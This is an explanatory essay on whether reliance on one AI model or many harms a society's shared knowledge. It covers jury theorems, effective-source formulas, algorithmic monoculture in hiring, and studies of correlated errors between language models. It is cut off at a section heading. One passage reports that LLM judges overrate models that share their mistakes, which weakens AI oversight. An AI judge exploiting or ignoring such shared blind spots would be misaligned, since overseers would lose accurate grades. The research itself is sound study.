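# One AI model for everyone or many different ones: the risks to collective knowledge

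## What would it mean for AI to make people think alike, or to split them apart?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now use them to look things up. Researchers who study how this affects public knowledge worry that a few similar systems will lead everyone into the same mistakes. They also worry about the opposite problem, that systems which adapt to each user will leave people without facts in common.

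Swiss women gained the right to vote in national elections in 1971. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for the year and all get the answer 1959, the year Swiss men voted the proposal down. Someone who doubts the date and asks a colleague hears 1959 again, because the colleague used the same chatbot. Students copy the date into essays, and some of the essays end up on the web. The mistake is small, but few people are left who would notice it.

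Now suppose that the million people get different answers. Admirers of Swiss democracy get 1959, when the first canton let women vote in its own elections. Critics get 1990, when a court forced the last canton to do the same. Others get 1971. Each date marks a real event, but only 1971 answers the question. This time many people have the right answer, but they have no easy way to settle the matter with the rest, who can all point to a chatbot response that supports their view.

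Both cases harm *collective epistemics*, which is how well a society as a whole forms accurate beliefs and corrects false ones. To correct a false belief, a society needs someone who doesn't hold it and enough common ground for other people to see that this person is right. Giving a million people identical answers removes the dissenter, and tailoring the answer to each of them removes the common ground.

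In a *monoculture*, most people rely on one model (the trained program inside a chatbot), or on several that give the same answers and make the same errors. Under *pluralism*, people rely on models that differ in their answers and errors. *Homogenization* is a fall in the variety of what models produce, or of what people produce with their help. *Fragmentation* is the loss of shared facts between groups or individuals who rely on different answers.

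Similar answers do no harm when they are right. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on the shrinking range of model output, acknowledges at the outset that a model will produce less varied text as it becomes more accurate and less toxic, and that this is not a problem. The paper is concerned with narrowing that reduces the range of views people encounter. It uses Peterson's term *knowledge collapse* for this, meaning a progressive narrowing of the information in circulation as people and models draw on model output.

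### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over passages from web pages, books and other text, compares its prediction of each next word (or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The model contains the date of Swiss women's suffrage only in the sense that, after a phrase such as "Swiss women won the vote in", the parameters give 1971 a high probability and 1959 a lower one. If most of the passages that gave the date had it wrong, the model would probably reproduce the error, and so would a competitor's model trained on the same passages.

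People or other programs then grade the model's answers, and the company adjusts the parameters to make well-graded answers more likely, a stage called *post-training*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to techniques applied at this stage. Much of the deliberate narrowing of answers also happens here. A model that gave 1971 seven times in ten before post-training might give it nearly every time afterwards, which is an improvement. But post-training can also narrow a model's answers to questions that have no settled answer, where varied replies would have been reasonable.

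Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The software gives the model text from a few of the results, and the model writes its answer from that text. A search can correct an error from training or introduce a new one. Two chatbots from rival companies will tend to agree if both draw on the same page. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) states more generally that the knowledge an AI agent produces depends on the data it can access, how it allocates its attention and what it retrieves.

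Chance also makes replies differ. Chatbot software usually picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so two people who ask the same question can get different replies even if the system has no information about either of them. The sameness of one model's replies is therefore a matter of degree, and they usually vary less on well-documented facts than on obscure ones.

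*Personalization* means changing a model's answers according to what it knows or infers about the user. The cheaper methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. With a memory feature, the software keeps notes from earlier conversations and adds some of them to the text that the model processes along with a new question. With user instructions, a person writes a standing request, such as "I am a nurse, skip the basics", and the software attaches it to every conversation. With separate tuning, a company trains a copy of the model further for a particular customer or audience, which changes the parameters. This costs more, so it suits groups better than individuals. Even without these methods, a model can infer something about the user from the wording of a question. "When did Swiss women get the vote?" may get a different answer from "Why did Switzerland take so disgracefully long?"

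Much of this tailoring is harmless or useful. A nurse and a ten-year-old should get different explanations of what a painkiller does. Tailoring threatens shared facts only when it changes the substance of an answer as well as its tone and level of detail, as when the nurse and the child's parents are given different maximum doses.

### One model or many, one answer or many

The number of chatbots on the market is not a reliable measure of how varied their answers are. Many chatbots can give the same answer, or a few can give different ones, as the date of the Swiss vote can illustrate.

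| | People get the same answer | People get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | Everyone asks one chatbot, which has no information about its users. All read 1959. | Everyone asks one chatbot, which tailors its replies from stored notes. Admirers of Switzerland read 1959 and critics read 1990. |
| **Many models** | Five companies' chatbots draw on the same mistaken web page. A user who switches from one to another reads 1959 again. | One company's chatbot gives 1959, another's 1971 and a third's 1990. A user who tries two of them learns that something is wrong. |

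Both cells on the left are monocultures. The lower one is more deceptive, because a careful person who checks one chatbot against another becomes more confident in an error that both chatbots make. A competition authority that broke up a dominant AI company would move its users from the top row to the bottom one, but might well leave them in the left column.

The single tailored model at the top right meets the definition of a monoculture, since everyone relies on one model, but it can fragment a society as much as a dozen conflicting models can. It could also produce both failures at once, by giving people different answers when the stored notes are relevant to the question and making the same mistake for everyone when they aren't.

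Having many different models creates pluralism, but whether people benefit from it depends on how they use the models. A user who tries two chatbots and notices that their answers differ benefits from the variety. If each group uses only its own chatbot, however, the same set of models leads to fragmentation.

### Where the two worries come from

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single variety, over a wide area. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the United States maize harvest because most of the hybrids planted there shared a genetic weakness. Computer security specialists borrowed the word in the early 2000s to describe a world in which nearly every office ran Microsoft Windows and a single flaw could expose them all. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied it to algorithms that make decisions,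 and proved that employers can make worse hires overall when they all screen applicants with the same algorithm, even an accurate one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* extends the idea to how people gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence. In this sense, a society could be a monoculture even if its members held varied opinions, because they could all have reached those opinions by the same method, with the same blind spots.

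The farming analogy understates the risk from AI in one respect and overstates it in another. A farmer can see when a blighted field turns brown, but a reader can't tell a false date from a true one by looking at it. But a company that discovers the false date can correct it for every user within days, whereas the maize growers had to wait for new seed.

The worry about fragmentation has a separate origin in the complaint that social media's recommendation algorithms polarize users. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, started from that complaint and considered future AI tools that tailor persuasion to the individual. It warned that if many groups used such tools for many causes, the world could splinter into isolated "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026)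 speculates that the splintering could go further, because a chatbot conversation involves only one person and one machine. The result could be "atomisation", with countless bubbles of one human each and separate standards in every bubble for what counts as true.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a broad review by thirty researchers, covers both worries. It defines these risks as threats to humanity's capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment, and it names three main mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people. AI also encourages cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. Finally, AI sets up feedback loops, between people and AI systems or among AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. The mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped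 checking answers is easier to mislead and passes on more of what the machine wrote.

Yang and colleagues think the feedback loops already drive homogenization, but say only that they "may potentially lead to fragmentation". Which one results plausibly depends on how many people share a loop. When millions of people write with one model's help and later models learn from the text, everyone's range of ideas narrows around the same centre. When a chatbot adapts to one person and that person's replies feed back into its memory, the range also narrows, but around a different centre for each user.

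Some of the difference in confidence between "already" and "potentially" may arise because uniformity is easier to observe than fragmentation. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times and measure how varied the answers are. To detect fragmentation, researchers would need to know what a chatbot told many real users with different histories, and the companies hold those records. Yang and colleagues don't treat either risk as inevitable. They think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how people reason, though not by default.

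### How many people get their facts from chatbots

Both worries grow as people rely more on AI. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems in February 2026. By November, OpenAI said ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. About one consumer message in five seeks information, roughly the same share as involve writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five on Google, but this ratio counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and traffic data give a different picture (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*).

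Many more Americans use chatbots to look things up than to follow the news. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and a quarter did so daily. Around four in ten of all adults used them to search for information, while 13% used them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August, 15% told Pew they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. 65% said they never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Even fewer adults, 8%, used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

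AI answers also reach people who never open a chatbot, through the summaries that search engines place above their results. In the February survey, six in ten US adults said they read these summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across them at least sometimes. Since half of adults do not use chatbots, that figure implies that roughly a quarter of the population sees AI answers only in search results. The estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different surveys.

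International figures are similar. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Again, only 1% called AI their main source. A monoculture, as defined above, requires most people to rely on the same model or on models that agree. That is not yet the case for news, though it is much closer for everyday facts, at least in the United States.

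The Reuters Institute also asked people what they do with chatbots' answers. In 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Only 4% of respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source, and people tend to overstate such habits. Of those who used chatbots for news, 33% had asked one to judge whether a news source was reliable, so they were checking sources with a tool whose own answers need checking.

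## When is a group more accurate than its members?

Asking a colleague or a second chatbot is a sensible way to check an answer, because two sources that err for different reasons seldom make the same mistake. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out how much a group can gain from this. His *jury theorem*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them right. It assumes that every member has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right answer. It also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no hint about whether another is. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

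If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for a group of 11 and 98% for a group of 101, because in a large group the share of right votes stays close to 60% and rarely falls below half. If each member is right only 40% of the time, however, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

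Now suppose that everyone defers to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Each member does far better than before, and the group is also right 90% of the time, whatever its size, because everyone casts the same vote. That is more accurate than a majority vote among 11 people who use their own judgement, but less accurate than one among 101. The break-even point is about 40 people. If the chatbot is wrong, nobody in the group holds the right answer, whereas a wrong majority among 101 independent people has usually won narrowly, so nearly half the group still holds the right answer and can argue for it.

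Much less copying would still cause most of this loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models with an "opinion leader", whom each of the others copies with some probability. If each of the 101 people copies the chatbot 30% of the time and otherwise thinks for themselves, the average person's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to between 90% and 91%. Whenever the chatbot is wrong, each person has only a 42% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.6), so the majority is nearly always wrong too. The group loses accuracy because it in effect counts the chatbot's opinion about 30 times. A group that knew everyone's accuracy would do best to give the chatbot one vote, with the weight of about five people's.

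### How many sources are a hundred sources?

Sources that do not copy one another can still make similar errors. The *effective number of sources* is the number of fully independent sources that would be as accurate together as a given set of partly correlated ones. To derive it, suppose N sources each estimate some quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, v, which is the average squared error. The average correlation between two sources' errors is r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

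If someone averages the N estimates, the variance of the result adds up N terms of size v, one for each source, and N(N − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of sources. Dividing the sum by N² gives

v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of k independent sources would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into 1 / (r + (1 − r)/N). As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, so for any positive r the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

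| Sources consulted | Effective number if r = 0.2 | Effective number if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.247 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.25 |

Survey statisticians have long used the quantity 1 + (N − 1)r, which they call the design effect, because ten interviews in one village provide less information about a country than ten interviews spread across it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Researchers now also use the formula to assess AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent ones.

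The ceiling is less rigid than the table suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives it for sources that all correlate equally and cautions against applying it to every pattern of correlation. Someone who has consulted ten sources with r = 0.8 gains almost nothing from ninety more of the same kind, but adding one fully independent, equally accurate source would raise the effective number from 1.22 to 2.22 if it is given enough weight. The formula also leaves out any bias that all sources share on every question. The social scientist Scott Page treats squared bias as a separate term in a crowd's error, and adding members does not reduce it.

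Agreement is also weaker evidence when errors are correlated. Suppose that five chatbots, each right 90% of the time, choose between two answers. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together once in 100,000 questions. If their errors are identical, this happens once in ten. The user sees the same unanimous panel in both cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often an ideal panel disagrees. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. Some disagreement is therefore normal among good sources. A panel that disagrees much less than this may be answering easy questions, or its members may share their errors.

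### What diversity adds to an estimate

Page's *diversity prediction theorem* applies to numerical estimates and does not require them to be independent. If a crowd's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then the crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity. Diversity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the crowd's.

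Switzerland has 26 cantons. Suppose that four people guess 18, 22, 34 and 38. Their average is 28, so the crowd is off by 2 and its squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 64, 16, 64 and 144, which average 72. The guesses' squared distances from 28 are 100, 36, 36 and 100, which average 68. The difference, 72 − 68, equals the crowd's squared error of 4, as the theorem requires. The crowd does well because two people guessed too low and two guessed too high.

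If all four adopt 34 because one of them sounds sure, diversity drops to zero and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 64. If they instead adopt the crowd's average, 28, diversity also drops to zero, but the crowd's squared error stays at 4 and every member ends up closer to the truth. Losing diversity does harm only when people converge on an answer less accurate than their average, or when they will later need the variety for another purpose.

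Advocates of diversity sometimes claim more than the theorem shows. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Page merely rearranged a standard statistical identity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the theorem's use as an argument for diversity, because ability and diversity do not play symmetrical roles in it. If a fifth person guesses 108 cantons, diversity rises from 68 to about 1,078, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 4 to 324. Extra diversity helps only if individual accuracy does not fall too much.

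Individuals who pursue accuracy can leave their group with too little diversity. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated agents who predicted an outcome from a few of its attributes, with each attribute they considered reducing their payoff. When agents could copy more successful predictors, the majority's predictions got worse. Majorities were most accurate, and individuals least accurate, when agents learned alone and earned more for being right if others were wrong.

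### Two employers and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) found a similar conflict between employers who would each have good reason to adopt the same tool. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

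A small example shows how a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring. Two firms choose from three applicants, one outstanding and two of little value to either firm. The evaluators' errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of applicants that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides its probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for humans and 2.2 for the algorithm, a human ranks the outstanding applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

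If both firms use humans, each hires the outstanding applicant 44.2% of the time. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 46.3% and its rival's falls to 43.1%. The rival can then improve its own chance by switching too, which leaves both at 43.8%. Both firms are now worse off than when they used humans, and the outstanding applicant goes unhired more often, even though each firm made the best choice given what the other did.

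When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses later has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant last, it does so for both firms, and neither evaluates the applicant again. With separate evaluators, an applicant whom one firm underrates may still be rated correctly by the other.

The general proof uses the same idea. A firm that chooses later hires better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's, if the two are equally accurate. It also hires better when its rival's ranking is poor, because the rival leaves more good applicants behind. Suppose the algorithm starts out as accurate as a human evaluator and gradually improves. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or with its own evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does only as well as a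 firm that uses a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm, which is worse than if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms prefer to use it, although together they would still hire better if neither did.

The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the combined quality of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, quality per firm falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone even when they share it. Under some assumptions about how evaluators err, sharing makes no difference, and under others a firm gains from using its rival's ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

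Hiring also differs from looking up a fact because a firm that loses an applicant to a competitor needs a second choice, whereas any number of people can believe that Swiss women won the vote in 1971. The hiring model applies better where a society benefits from covering many possibilities, as when laboratories choose which hypotheses to test or newsrooms choose which documents to investigate. If they all use the same ranking, they will all overlook the same hypotheses or documents.

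### What happens when people see each other's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested how people's estimates change when they learn what others think. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich worked in groups of 12, each alone in a cubicle. They estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, all twelve estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two.

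The students' first answers showed why crowds can be useful. Police had registered 198 murders. A few huge guesses pushed the students' average estimate up to 838, but the geometric mean, which gives such guesses less influence, was 174. Once students saw others' estimates, their guesses became much less diverse, while the error of the geometric mean did not change significantly. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses. Students also became more confident, although the group had not become more accurate.

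The title overstates the harm, since the crowd's central estimate did not get worse and even improved slightly. But people relying on the group lost a useful warning. When twelve guesses are scattered, a reader can tell that nobody knows the answer, but after a few rounds the students' guesses were close enough together to suggest more knowledge than the group had. The effects were weaker on easier questions, and because the students all came from one university, it is hard to tell how strong the effects would be elsewhere.

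Other research finds that influence can help. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to reproduce results of an earlier experiment, and argues that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Becker and Brackbill report experiments in which influence reliably improved the crowd's estimates in decentralized networks, where no single member has outsized influence. A network in which one chatbot answers millions of people is extremely centralized. But the chatbot may also be far more accurate than a student guessing at murder statistics, so it could reduce both the crowd's diversity and its error.

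### Why disagreement needs common ground

The mathematical argument for variety so far assumes that somebody collects the group's answers, but a society rarely votes on a fact. If most people believe an event happened in 1971 and a minority believes it happened in 1959, the minority learns nothing from the majority unless its members find out about the disagreement and have some reason to take the other side seriously.

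Suppose 99 people judge questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all 99 would be right 98% of the time. If they instead split into nine groups of 11, and each group follows only its own majority, any one group is right about 75% of the time. On an average question about two of the nine groups are wrong, and all nine are right on only 8% of questions. Each person is as accurate and independent as before, but the groups are less accurate than the full 99 because each pools fewer judgements.

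Pooling requires that people answer the same question. People asked when Swiss women gained the vote may give different years without disagreeing, because 1959, 1971 and 1990 all mark real events in the history of Swiss women's suffrage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections, in which one voter may be judging who would best serve the public good and another who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. If the question is ambiguous, it is also unclear which answers are correct.

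People who disagree about the same question also need evidence that both sides can examine and some agreement about what counts as good evidence. An official record of the 1971 vote settles a dispute about the date between two people who both trust official records. But one of them might ask a chatbot whether the record is reliable, and the chatbot, guided by that person's earlier remarks, might say it isn't. The two would then be arguing about the record instead of the date, and the same could happen with any other source.

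Public correction also depends on *common knowledge*, meaning facts that people know, know that others know, and so on. A minister who gives the wrong date in a speech risks embarrassment only if the audience will notice and the minister expects it to. Even if every listener knows the right date, objecting will seem pointless or eccentric if each assumes that the others have read something different.

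People who rely on the same evidence also go wrong together when it misleads them. The encyclopedia gives a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads people on one question in ten and is otherwise sound, even an enormous group is wrong on one question in ten. A group that relies on a 90% accurate chatbot has the same 90% limit. However, people can inspect public evidence, reinterpret it and add to it, whereas someone who receives only a conclusion has little to examine or build on.

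The order in which people think and talk can ease the conflict between variety and common ground. Discussion makes a group's members more alike, but it also gives each of them more sources to draw on, and according to the encyclopedia it usually improves their judgement. Lorenz and colleagues' results suggest collecting independent answers before the discussion starts. Scientific communities benefit from a similar but longer process called *transient diversity*, in which they explore rival ideas before settling on one.

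### Which assumptions fail in real societies

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's original theorem: members are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, judge independently, and choose between exactly two options. The limit to two options matters least. With several options, the most popular answer still becomes reliable as the group grows, provided each member is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, even if they choose the right one less than half the time.

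The assumption of equal competence matters more. People differ widely in what they know, and adding poorly informed members to a well-informed group can lower its accuracy. The theorem also assumes that members report what they believe, but people sometimes say what their friends or employers want to hear.

The assumption that people are more often right than wrong may hold on average but fail badly on some questions. A popular misconception or a forged document can push most people's chance of being right below 50%, and adding more people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A society most needs correction on these questions, and a chatbot that contradicts the majority could do more good there than another thousand independent voters.

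The independence assumption almost always fails. Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but voters who have read the same newspapers, attended similar schools and heard the same witnesses tend to make the same mistakes. Conditioning on these shared influences, that is, asking whether errors are independent among people who have all seen the same evidence, can make the assumption hold in theory. The encyclopedia explains that this replaces one problem with another, because the shared evidence will be misleading in some cases, and in those cases people are no longer more often right than wrong. Researchers can seldom observe enough of the influences on a human population to say how far independence fails. AI models are easier to study, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to each of them and compare the errors.

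## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with more than 350 models, the newest from late 2024, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice exam questions. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 harder questions.

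Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models guessing among them at random would match 33% of the time. Real pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random guesses would match 13% of the time, and real pairs matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random guessing would.

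Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models are related.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made matching mistakes more often than other models. More accurate models also made matching mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the mistakes of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Someone who switches from two mediocre chatbots to two excellent ones will therefore see fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more likely to match.

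### Do better models err more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree on all questions, right or wrong, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

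Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 36% of questions. Both would be wrong on 16%, and on a third of those (5.3% of all questions) they would pick the same wrong option, so they would agree on 41.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.49. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones close to 1. When researchers can see the probability a model gives to each option, CAPA uses those probabilities, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer doesn't count as identical to one that is 99% sure.

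Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so that others can run and alter them.

The most recent test had a similar result. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies in 400 cases with a known right choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models, right about 66% of the time, had an error correlation of only 0.20. None of the studies here tested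 the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026, so whether the trend continues is unknown.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it. If two models are independently right on 95% of two-option questions and the answer key is wrong on 3% of them, both models will usually answer that 3% correctly and be marked wrong. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.33, even though they share no weakness. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. The study checked how sensitive its results were to wrong labels, but it did so for the small models, for which a few wrong labels hardly matter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also lists flawed questions as a possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, though that sample contained only 46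 questions.

### Biased judges and rejected applicants

AI companies often use one model as a judge to grade another model's answers. Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect the grades when the judge has no answer key. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself.

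Goel and colleagues found that this favouritism extends to any model that makes similar mistakes, whoever built it. One judge, the largest of three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If companies use such judges during post-training, the judges will give high scores to mistakes they share with the model being trained, and training will reinforce those mistakes.

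Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to simulate hiring, to test the theory of algorithmic monoculture on real résumés. The models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When the firms used various models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would be 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all the firms used one model, because every firm would pick the same quarter.

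The 0.3% figure is a harsh standard, since firms that judged well would also agree that some people don't suit the job. In a fuller simulation, with one vacancy per firm, a shared model looked less bad for applicants. The firms still had to fill their posts, and applicants with several offers could choose the job they liked best. Firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from one of the AI companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but their accuracy more than made up for it.

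### Can several models see the future better than one?

The answers to exam questions are already known, so models may have learned them, or the same wrong answers, from the same pages. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested forecasts instead, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and later learn how well they did. In the first of three studies, three models of the 2024 generation (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions. All the questions had been settled by then, so the models might have read about some of the outcomes.

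Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro dropped the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro reports 1.3).

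This correlation makes the models look more alike than they are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. If two people forecast coin tosses by each picking 40% or 60% at random before every toss, their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors correlate at 0.96 because the coin lands the same way for both. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human figure comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared flaw.

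In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If forecasters were copying chatbots, the Metaculus community's forecast should have moved towards the models' forecasts. It did move slightly, but this may be because people and models were both closer to the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for that, the community had closed an estimated 2.3% of its distance from the models, with a margin of error from −2.7% to 7.3%.

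With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its second measurement was also from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy a chatbot, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'. We can learn little from this result about people who consult a chatbot on a subject they don't know.

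In the third study, Spiro compared the biases of people and models across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two were closely correlated (0.87). On technology, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Five topics are too few to support strong conclusions, and the change was not statistically significant. But if the early resemblance is real, the models learned human misjudgements from human writing, and a person who consults one as an independent check may just confirm their own bias.

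*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction markets in which the traders were AI models. In a prediction market, traders bet on possible answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Increasing the number of copies to forty did not improve the market's accuracy.

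Using different models helped only a little. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 between small models from four different developers. At that level, ten forecasters are worth about 2.2 independent ones, a gain of less than one independent forecaster over ten copies of the same model.

### Shared mistakes or just hard questions?

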